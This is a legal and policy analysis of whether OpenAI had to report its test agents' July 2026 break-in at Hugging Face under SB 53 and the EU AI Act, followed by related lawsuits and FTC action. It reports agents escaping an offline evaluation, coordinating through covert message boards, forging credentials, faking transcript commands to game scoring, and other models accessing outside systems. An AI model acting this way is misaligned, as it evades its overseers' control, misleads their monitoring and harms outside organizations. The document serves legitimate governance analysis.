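California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the most serious known break-in by AI agents, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, although the EU AI Act may not have required this. In both California and the EU, whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on how much harm it has caused. An internal model can escape its developer's control without harming anyone outside the company.

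### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to use a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

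About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

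Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began its own investigation after a security alert on July 19, found the link to Hugging Face the next day, and said so publicly on July 21.

By then the agents had also spent almost a week attacking OpenAI's own network. They forged administrator credentials, gained full control of a research cluster, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a monitoring tool.

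OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents using a message board, but let the evaluation continue.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Anthropic disclosed a milder case in October. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form but found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

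### Was it a critical safety incident in California?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. A developer must report these incidents to OES within 15 days. If it discovers that one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody reported an injury |
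| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The break-ins partly fit the second kind. Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, the types of conduct that count include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. Both happened in July. But the risk must also reach the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen code might count, but there is no sign of losses near that size.

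A risk normally materializes only when the feared event happens, so a small loss is probably not "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", even if the attack could easily have caused a huge one. Someone could argue that any harm is enough because the provision refers only to "harm", but that reading is strained.

California lawmakers chose to include the injury requirement for stolen weights. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that they had weakened a provision on hacking so that companies would have to report a hack only if it caused physical harm. New York's bill at the time, which was later amended, would have required a report even if the hack only had the potential to cause serious harm.

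### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth kind of incident doesn't require any harm, but it excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". For example, when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a programming test and hide it, OpenAI was trying to elicit deception, so it would not have had to report the result.

That exception probably does not cover the July events. ExploitGym was designed to test whether a model can hack a particular piece of software, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The statute's exception does not cover every evaluation, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. Some of the earlier activity also happened during training, which is not an evaluation. A company could still argue that anyone who tests hacking with reduced safeguards should expect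 some tampering.

There is good evidence of deception. METR found that agents had successfully faked some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They did this because they wrongly believed the scoring software would check how they got their answers. OpenAI could argue that scoring software is not part of its "controls or monitoring". But its staff also rely on transcripts to understand what agents did, so a fake command could mislead them too.

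The forged credentials fit the provision better. The agents used them to get past access controls on OpenAI's own systems, and using a forged credential is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense of the words.

The last condition, that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. SB 53 does not specify how to measure an increase or what to compare it with. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, which suggests that the risk had increased. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the faked commands themselves did little to make a billion-dollar disaster more likely. The case for reporting the incident under this provision was reasonable but not clear.

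The state disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The full reports from OpenAI and METR came out 16 days later. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the provision on deception did not apply to this incident.

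There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report with OES, but the public has no right to see such reports, so one may exist. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

If the provision on deception did apply, the deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. If the July 19 alert counted, the 15-day deadline would have been August 3. If the team that saw unauthorized internet access in late May had also found reportable deception, the deadline would have been around mid-June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

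### Was it a serious incident in the EU?

Under Article 55 of the Act, a company whose general-purpose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", and about possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
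- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

No death or injury is known, and Hugging Face contained the attack, so the damage to its systems was not irreversible. A company may have breached fundamental-rights obligations, because OpenAI said that its agents obtained limited private data, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. But someone would have to show that the data was personal and that a company had broken a legal duty to protect it.

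The attack could also count as serious harm to property, because the agents had taken over servers and copied private code. The Act sets no minimum amount of damage, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the harm was serious.

The Code applies more clearly because it mentions cyberattacks. Companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, must normally send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is two days for harm to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on July 20, so the five-day deadline would have been July 25. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also causes one of the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49).

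Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported, but that it may not require this for future incidents. They note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

Both parts of that conclusion are plausible because the incident involved both a commercial model and a research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, and its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole incident was outside the Act. If only the research model had taken part, the company could have relied on the exemption for research and development. Constantin likewise reported that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the break-ins.

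Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider and refers to "serious incidents" without specifying that a released model must have caused them. OpenAI has already released models with systemic risk, so the AI Office could still argue that the company must report serious incidents involving its other models. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had never released such a model.

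### Which incidents did OpenAI report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but that does not prove it had to. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks OpenAI may have done this with the German-language wiki that its agents took over. Hennis could not easily match the takeover to any of the four kinds of harm.

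Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Hennis wrote on September 8 that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed a report the day before, which matches The Next Web's account. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the company had not reported it.

The May incident at RubyGems, a software repository, is a clearer example of an incident that OpenAI did not report. It became public only in September, when independent security researchers described it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

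The researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the repository for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. If OpenAI is right, it is hard to see which of the four kinds of harm occurred. Euractiv presented the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly.

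A narrow reading is a problem in practice because the company that causes an incident is also the first to judge how serious it was, and it may not know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* shows that the company took weeks to understand events that some of its staff had seen in May. A regulator that receives a report only after the company has decided the incident was serious cannot help correct a mistaken judgment.

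### If the agents had stayed inside

If the agents had never reached Hugging Face and had attacked only OpenAI's own network, as they did from July 13 to 19, they would still have forged credentials, taken over a research cluster and read hundreds of secrets. The failure of control would have been much the same, but nobody outside OpenAI would have been harmed.

In California, only the provision on deception could apply. Under the Act, damage to OpenAI's own systems might count as harm to property, since the definition does not specify whose property. But if the company revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the cluster within a few days, it could reasonably say that the harm was not serious, and no customer or other company would be in a position to dispute that.

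This gap matters in practice because of automated AI research. A research agent could sabotage a training run and waste $20 million worth of computing power, far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. It could also change how the next model behaves, which might cause no visible harm for months. If the agent hid what it had done, the provision on deception might require a report, but only if the company caught the agent and decided that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

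In August, Whitford (2026) described the wider problem in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* as how to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that do not pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider near misses. Hennis points out that a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework, even though the Act never uses the term. But the company does not have to report it to the AI Office as a serious incident.

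### Would the quarterly summaries catch it?

The state could learn about failures that stay inside a company from SB 53's quarterly summaries, which are required even if no one is harmed. A company that assessed the takeover of its research cluster would have to summarize that assessment. If it described its controls as effective and left out the takeover, it might also violate the ban on misleading statements.

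The summaries could still omit an incident like the one in July. The events happened during testing and training, and SB 53 does not define "internal use". The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that use does not include development. OpenAI could argue that an agent being tested was not in internal use.

The summaries are also slow. On the default schedule, OES might learn at the end of September about an attack the company discovered on July 19, more than ten weeks earlier.

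A shorter interval between summaries would not have solved the problem. A company on the default schedule would have sent a summary at the end of June, just after the June 27 alert and less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the staff who saw the alert did not think it was serious enough to stop the evaluation, and OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. Even an honest summary would probably have left out the risk, because the people responsible for assessing it did not yet understand it.

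### Reporting near misses

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a rule would cover an attack on a company's own cluster, whether or not it was a test. The change OpenAI proposed to California in August would not, because it concerned only breaches of third parties' security.

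A duty to report near misses would need a threshold. Agents often try things they are not supposed to do, and a regulator that received a report about every blocked command would struggle to find the important reports. One possible threshold is whether an agent gained access that its developer had tried to deny it. This would have covered the unauthorized internet access in May, but would not cover an agent that asked for a forbidden file and received an error message.

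GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not require. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI because the company invited them. Their work did not cover the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's response to the incident. METR acknowledged it had been aware that its work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A legal requirement for investigations would reduce that worry, since a company could not avoid scrutiny by not inviting investigators. GovAI's proposal to test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly could help with incidents that only the company knows about.

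The federal government has started to build its own reporting process. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies then published practices for handling incidents during training, but Hoefer notes that these are voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

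## Does general liability law reach harm from internal use?

General liability law applies to an unreleased model once it harms someone outside the company that built it. The injured person does not have to show that the company placed the model on the market, earned $500 million, or used the model extensively. Liability is therefore the broadest basis for the claim that existing rules already cover internal deployment, and California began to test it in court in November 2026. But if an internal model harms nobody, or only its developer, usually nobody has a reason to sue.

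Commenting on Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI, EPIC said, "No law has an AI exemption." The suit includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). It concerns ChatGPT, a product anyone can use, but people could bring the same claims over a model that nobody outside the company has seen, although they would find them harder to prove.

### What a claimant has to prove

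Suppose a company uses a research agent only in-house. The agent gets onto the internet and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day while looking for spare computing power. A patient who needed urgent surgery has to wait and suffers a lasting injury. The patient, the hospital and the state would have different claims. The details vary by state, but California's rules matter most for now because the main suits over the Hugging Face break-in are there.

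| Claim | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone the carelessness injured | Compensation |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Anyone the activity injured | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | The state, and people with a special injury of their own | Removal of the hazard, and compensation for private claimants |
| Unfair competition | The state, and people who lost money or property | Changes to business practices, repayment, and penalties if the state sues |
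| Computer crime | Owners of the computers or data, and prosecutors | Compensation, a ban on further access, and criminal penalties |

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. The duty is easy to prove because California's Civil Code makes people responsible by default for injuries their carelessness causes. The patient must also show that the company could have foreseen this general kind of harm, which would be easy if its agents had escaped before.

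The parties would mostly dispute what counts as reasonable care. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that it needed to strengthen its "monitoring during internal testing", according to KQED. A claimant in a later case could cite this to show that the company knew what precaution to take. The company might answer that its competitors do no better. Johnson (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But following common practice does not by itself prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios on board, although most tug companies did not supply them either.

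The hospital would have more trouble recovering its lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not sue in negligence for income lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property. The hospital would have to argue that the agent damaged its computers or data rather than merely interrupting its business.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. The patient would have to persuade a judge that running the agent is one of these activities, and that the injury was the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. To decide whether an activity qualifies, California courts weigh six factors, including how likely and how serious the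 harm is, whether reasonable care would remove the risk, and whether the activity is common.

OpenAI's statement that capable agents can now work around technical controls would help the patient, because it suggests that even a careful developer might lose control. But businesses everywhere now use AI agents, so a court would probably want a narrower category than the use of capable agents, such as testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards removed. No court appears to have accepted either category. The claim is also hard to combine with negligence. The patient's lawyers may plead both, but a jury is unlikely to believe both that better precautions would have prevented the injury and that no precautions were good enough.

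A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water or safe streets. It must affect a considerable number of people at once. A single hospital shutdown might not qualify, but a company that kept running agents after several had escaped might be creating a continuing hazard for everyone with a computer. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld much of an order requiring former lead paint manufacturers to pay to remove the paint from older homes. Other courts are more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a public nuisance.

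California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. An "unlawful" practice can be a violation of almost any other law, and a "fraudulent" one only has to be likely to mislead the public. The attorney general does not have to prove any loss. A private claimant must have lost money or property, and even then cannot recover damages.

Computer-crime law seems the most natural fit for a break-in, but liability depends on what the defendant knew or intended. Section 502 of California's Penal Code applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. Above the Law calls the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "infamously broad", but it also generally requires intentional access. The company in the example never wanted its agent to target a hospital. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish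 (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the federal act at all when an autonomous agent does the hacking. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain too, because the computer-misuse law there dates from 1990 and may not cover a company that was only negligent or reckless in releasing a harmful system.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its parent foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision from 1872. The state has not yet had to prove any of its allegations.

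The suit is almost entirely about models that OpenAI had not released. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it trains and experiments with models. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) connects that claim to the state's criticism of OpenAI's security practices.

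According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number alone does not show how dangerous these incidents were, because a loss of control could mean a coordinated attack lasting days or one agent briefly reaching a website that should have been blocked. But even 80 minor escapes would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen a serious one.

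Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI before suing. It alleges that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If true, this weakens the argument that subpoenas make up for the state's lack of investigative powers under SB 53. An attorney general who gets a poor answer to a subpoena has to ask a judge to enforce it, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath.

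OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information. His claim about sharing information is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

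The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defense, because a company can be negligent or misleading even if its competitors are too. It is stronger as an argument about remedies, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Meta or Google, which have all disclosed break-ins by their own models.

### What the state could win

California wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices as well as financial penalties, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). Barmann describes the money as damages, but the suit's caption lists civil penalties. Those go to the government, so the suit would not compensate Hugging Face.

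The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Misleading statements can lead to far larger penalties because a company may make them to many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over surgical mesh under this law and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had counted each of the company's misleading communications as a separate violation. OpenAI could therefore face larger penalties for any misleading statements to customers about its testing than for the testing itself.

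The court-ordered changes would probably matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its test agents, keep them off the internet, or report escapes. OpenAI could not revise such an order by publishing a new version, as it can with its own framework.

The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public fits long-established law, and the state can support it by comparing OpenAI's public assurances with its internal records. The nuisance claim fits less well. The Hugging Face attack had one main victim, so the state has to treat the continuing risk as the nuisance. The state describes a danger to any computer connected to the internet, and Barmann notes that it mentions power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI can answer that none of its agents has taken down a power grid, and that it has tightened its testing since July.

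The complaint also cites the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which harmed only OpenAI, as evidence that the company could not control its models. If nothing had left the company's network, the state would have found it much harder to sue over such a takeover and might not have known about it.

### Why not SB 53?

Neither the caption of the complaint nor the opening paragraphs that summarize the state's case cite SB 53. The state could still argue that a violation of SB 53 was one of OpenAI's unlawful practices, because a statute can support an unfair competition claim without appearing in the caption. But the state would normally have to sue under SB 53 itself to collect that law's larger penalties, and it has not framed the case that way.

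There are good practical reasons for this. OpenAI would surely quote the OES official who said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Anyone claiming that OpenAI had broken its SB 53 framework would also have to overcome the argument that the company's strictest promises about internal use are in a different document.

The Unfair Competition Law largely avoids both problems. It requires no minimum amount of harm, and a misleading assurance can violate it wherever the company made it. If OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework led people to believe that certain safeguards were in place when they were not, the state could bring a claim without proving that the document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. Keeping ambitious promises out of the compliance document therefore protects a company less than it would if only SB 53 applied.

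This is good evidence that general liability law covers internal deployment, because California was able to sue over unreleased models without a new law. The state brought its most important case against a frontier developer mainly under two much older statutes, even though the governor had signed SB 53, a law written for such developers, fourteen months earlier. That choice suggests that the older laws were easier to use, though it doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

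### The nonprofit's suit

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the same court seven weeks before California did. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, dated September 29, in detail. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant".

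LASST argues that OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents did the hacking and nobody at the company told them to. It cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" makes this rule especially useful in cases about internal deployment, because it applies whether or not the developer ever offered the AI to customers.

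But section 1714.46 removes only one defense. A company can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness usually means that people strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it.

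LASST's best evidence is its account that OpenAI took a compromised software tool offline on July 5 and resumed the evaluations two days later, and that agents soon built a new message board. It also alleges that OpenAI turned off cyber safeguards and gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. But OpenAI has written that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the earlier message board. If that is right, the company failed to connect its own warnings, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate ignorance. Carelessness would be enough for a negligence claim but not for section 502.

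LASST also needs the right to sue. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or data can sue directly under section 502, so LASST relies on the Unfair Competition Law and must show that it has itself lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. That could qualify, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's supreme court accepted that an organization loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit.

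LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, and suggested there were "structural reasons" for this. Whitmer did not explain them in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes. One plausible reason is that AI companies are one another's customers, suppliers and partners, so a lawsuit could cost the plaintiff more in lost business than it recovered. Liability law relies on victims to bring claims, so it works less well when the most likely victims of an escaped agent are other technology companies.

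OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST is asking for two court orders and its legal fees, but no other money. The first order would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents. It would add little to existing law, and OpenAI could again dispute what it "knew" after the next escape. The second would bar unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and could affect how OpenAI tests its models. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

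### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. It began looking into AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It publicly confirmed the investigation on September 30, as reported in the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

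In October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, which work much like subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to a source familiar with them cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with privacy policies and marketing materials. It plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations later.

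The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC, like California, may compare what the companies promised with what they did. Otherwise, it would have to show that a practice was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. The FTC can act before the injury happens, but it has to identify consumers at risk. That is possible when an agent breaks into a platform that holds people's data, but it would be much harder when an agent only trains models on its developer's own cluster.

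The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also focused on releases, echoing other officials' view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. A company could agree with that view and still use an unsafe model internally.

As of early December, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. Even if it does, it usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Such an order could require outside security assessments, which would give the government regular information about the company's internal practices that it does not get under SB 53.

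### Does the threat of a lawsuit make companies more careful?

Defenders of existing law can argue that liability works before anyone is hurt, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Bonta made a similar point when announcing the suit, saying that a company should not build or test dangerous products without proper safeguards, whether they are cars or toys. Liability also places the cost of prevention on the developer, rather than on the hospitals and banks that would otherwise have to pay to protect themselves from its experiments.

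The duty of reasonable care has an advantage over a safety framework because the company does not write it. It also becomes stricter as people learn more about the risks, without new legislation. A developer that loses control of an agent in 2027 will find it harder to argue that this was unforeseeable than it would have in 2025.

A state may not have to wait for harm either. California courts can stop a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. In its suit over ChatGPT, Florida asked a court on September 28 for a temporary order to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If granted, the order would restrict how OpenAI builds unreleased models, even though the suit is about a released product.

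The record so far does not show that the threat of lawsuits is enough to prevent harm from internal use. Negligence and nuisance law applied throughout the spring and summer of 2026, and the break-ins happened anyway. That evidence is limited, because nobody can count the accidents that fear of liability prevented. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, before any of the suits over the break-in, but it was already under pressure from state officials, customers and the press.

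Lawsuits are also slow. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a contested case of this size could take years. OpenAI will probably have replaced its current models several times before a judge decides whether it tested the old ones properly.

### Tracing harm back to an internal model

A victim must connect the injury to the company's conduct, but when the model is internal, the company has nearly all the evidence. If OpenAI had not identified its own agents after the July attack, a claimant might never have known whom to sue. Claimants also depend on the company to preserve its records, and 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to do so in an August letter, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

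The connection is even weaker when the harm comes through another model. For example, a research agent might secretly alter the training of its company's next product, and eight months later the product might give a customer dangerous advice. The customer might have a claim against the company for the faulty product without knowing about the agent, and the case might end without anyone finding out that the agent caused the fault. If the agent was still training other models, the lawsuit would not stop it.

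If the agent only wasted computing power on the company's own cluster, the company would bear the loss. It would have a strong financial reason to prevent such sabotage, but that reason would not include the risk to everyone else if the same agent later escaped.

### Harm larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

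Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but the company would be spending twice what it could expect to save.

The largest AI developers could pay for some harms that legally count as catastrophic, since SB 53's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. But liability fails for the disasters people worry about most from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. Bankruptcy would limit what survivors could recover, and money could not compensate the dead.

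Proposals to make liability work for catastrophes would mostly require changing the law. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, based on the much larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has the money. But California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages. Weil also favors compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on internal safeguards but would need a new statute.

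### Faster research is not an injury

Nobody has a liability claim merely because a company's research has sped up. If an internal agent lets a company make two years of progress in one year, competitors may lose business and the public may face a dangerous capability sooner, but courts do not normally treat either as an injury. Competition is lawful, and people usually cannot recover damages for being exposed to additional risk alone.

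In a passage about the pace of AI development, the state's complaint says that AI companies are "rapidly seeking to achieve recursive self-improvement" and gives this as a reason why safeguards are essential. But the wrongs it alleges are unsafe testing and misleading statements, which would be just as unlawful if the company's research were slow.

In theory, California's attorney general could argue that automating research faster than people can supervise it is an "unfair" business practice, and would not have to show that anyone had lost money. But a judge would have to decide how much supervision is enough and how fast is too fast, and no statute, industry standard or earlier case sets either limit.

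## Do these laws treat automated AI research itself as a hazard?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not treat automated AI research as a hazard in itself. They cover it only as a possible cause of a catastrophe, and their definitions of catastrophe do not mention it. The EU's Code names it as one of many capabilities that can give rise to a risk. A company that signs the Code therefore has to consider automated research when it assesses other risks, mainly the risk of losing control of a model. None of these rules sets a level of automation or a pace of research at which a company must act.

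### California's definition

The California Legislature built SB 53 around the term "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

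- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These laws do not list AI research as a hazard. If a model designs training methods, runs experiments and writes most of its successor's code, none of that work is a listed hazard as long as the model does what its developer asked.

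The words "single incident" also leave out harm that builds up slowly. If a research agent sabotaged a hundred training runs worth $20 million each, the company would lose $2 billion, but each loss would be a small fraction of the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so a lawyer might argue that one hidden flaw in the agent made the whole series a single incident.

The definition also covers harm caused by a different model from the one the developer uses, because it refers to the model that causes the harm as "a frontier model." Suppose an agent hides a flaw in the next model, which later escapes and does $2 billion of damage. The company's use of the agent would have contributed materially to that incident. A company assessing an internal research model therefore arguably has to consider what the model's successors might do, at least as far as the company can foresee. This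 is probably the best basis in SB 53 for covering automated research.

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could set one for the ability to automate AI research. If it didn't, the attorney general would have no obvious ground to object.

New York's RAISE Act treats automated AI research the same way California's law does. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

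### The EU's definitions

The EU AI Act comes closer in Recital 110. It lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified by the time lawmakers wrote it, including models making copies of themselves or "training other models" (European Commission, *Recital 110*).

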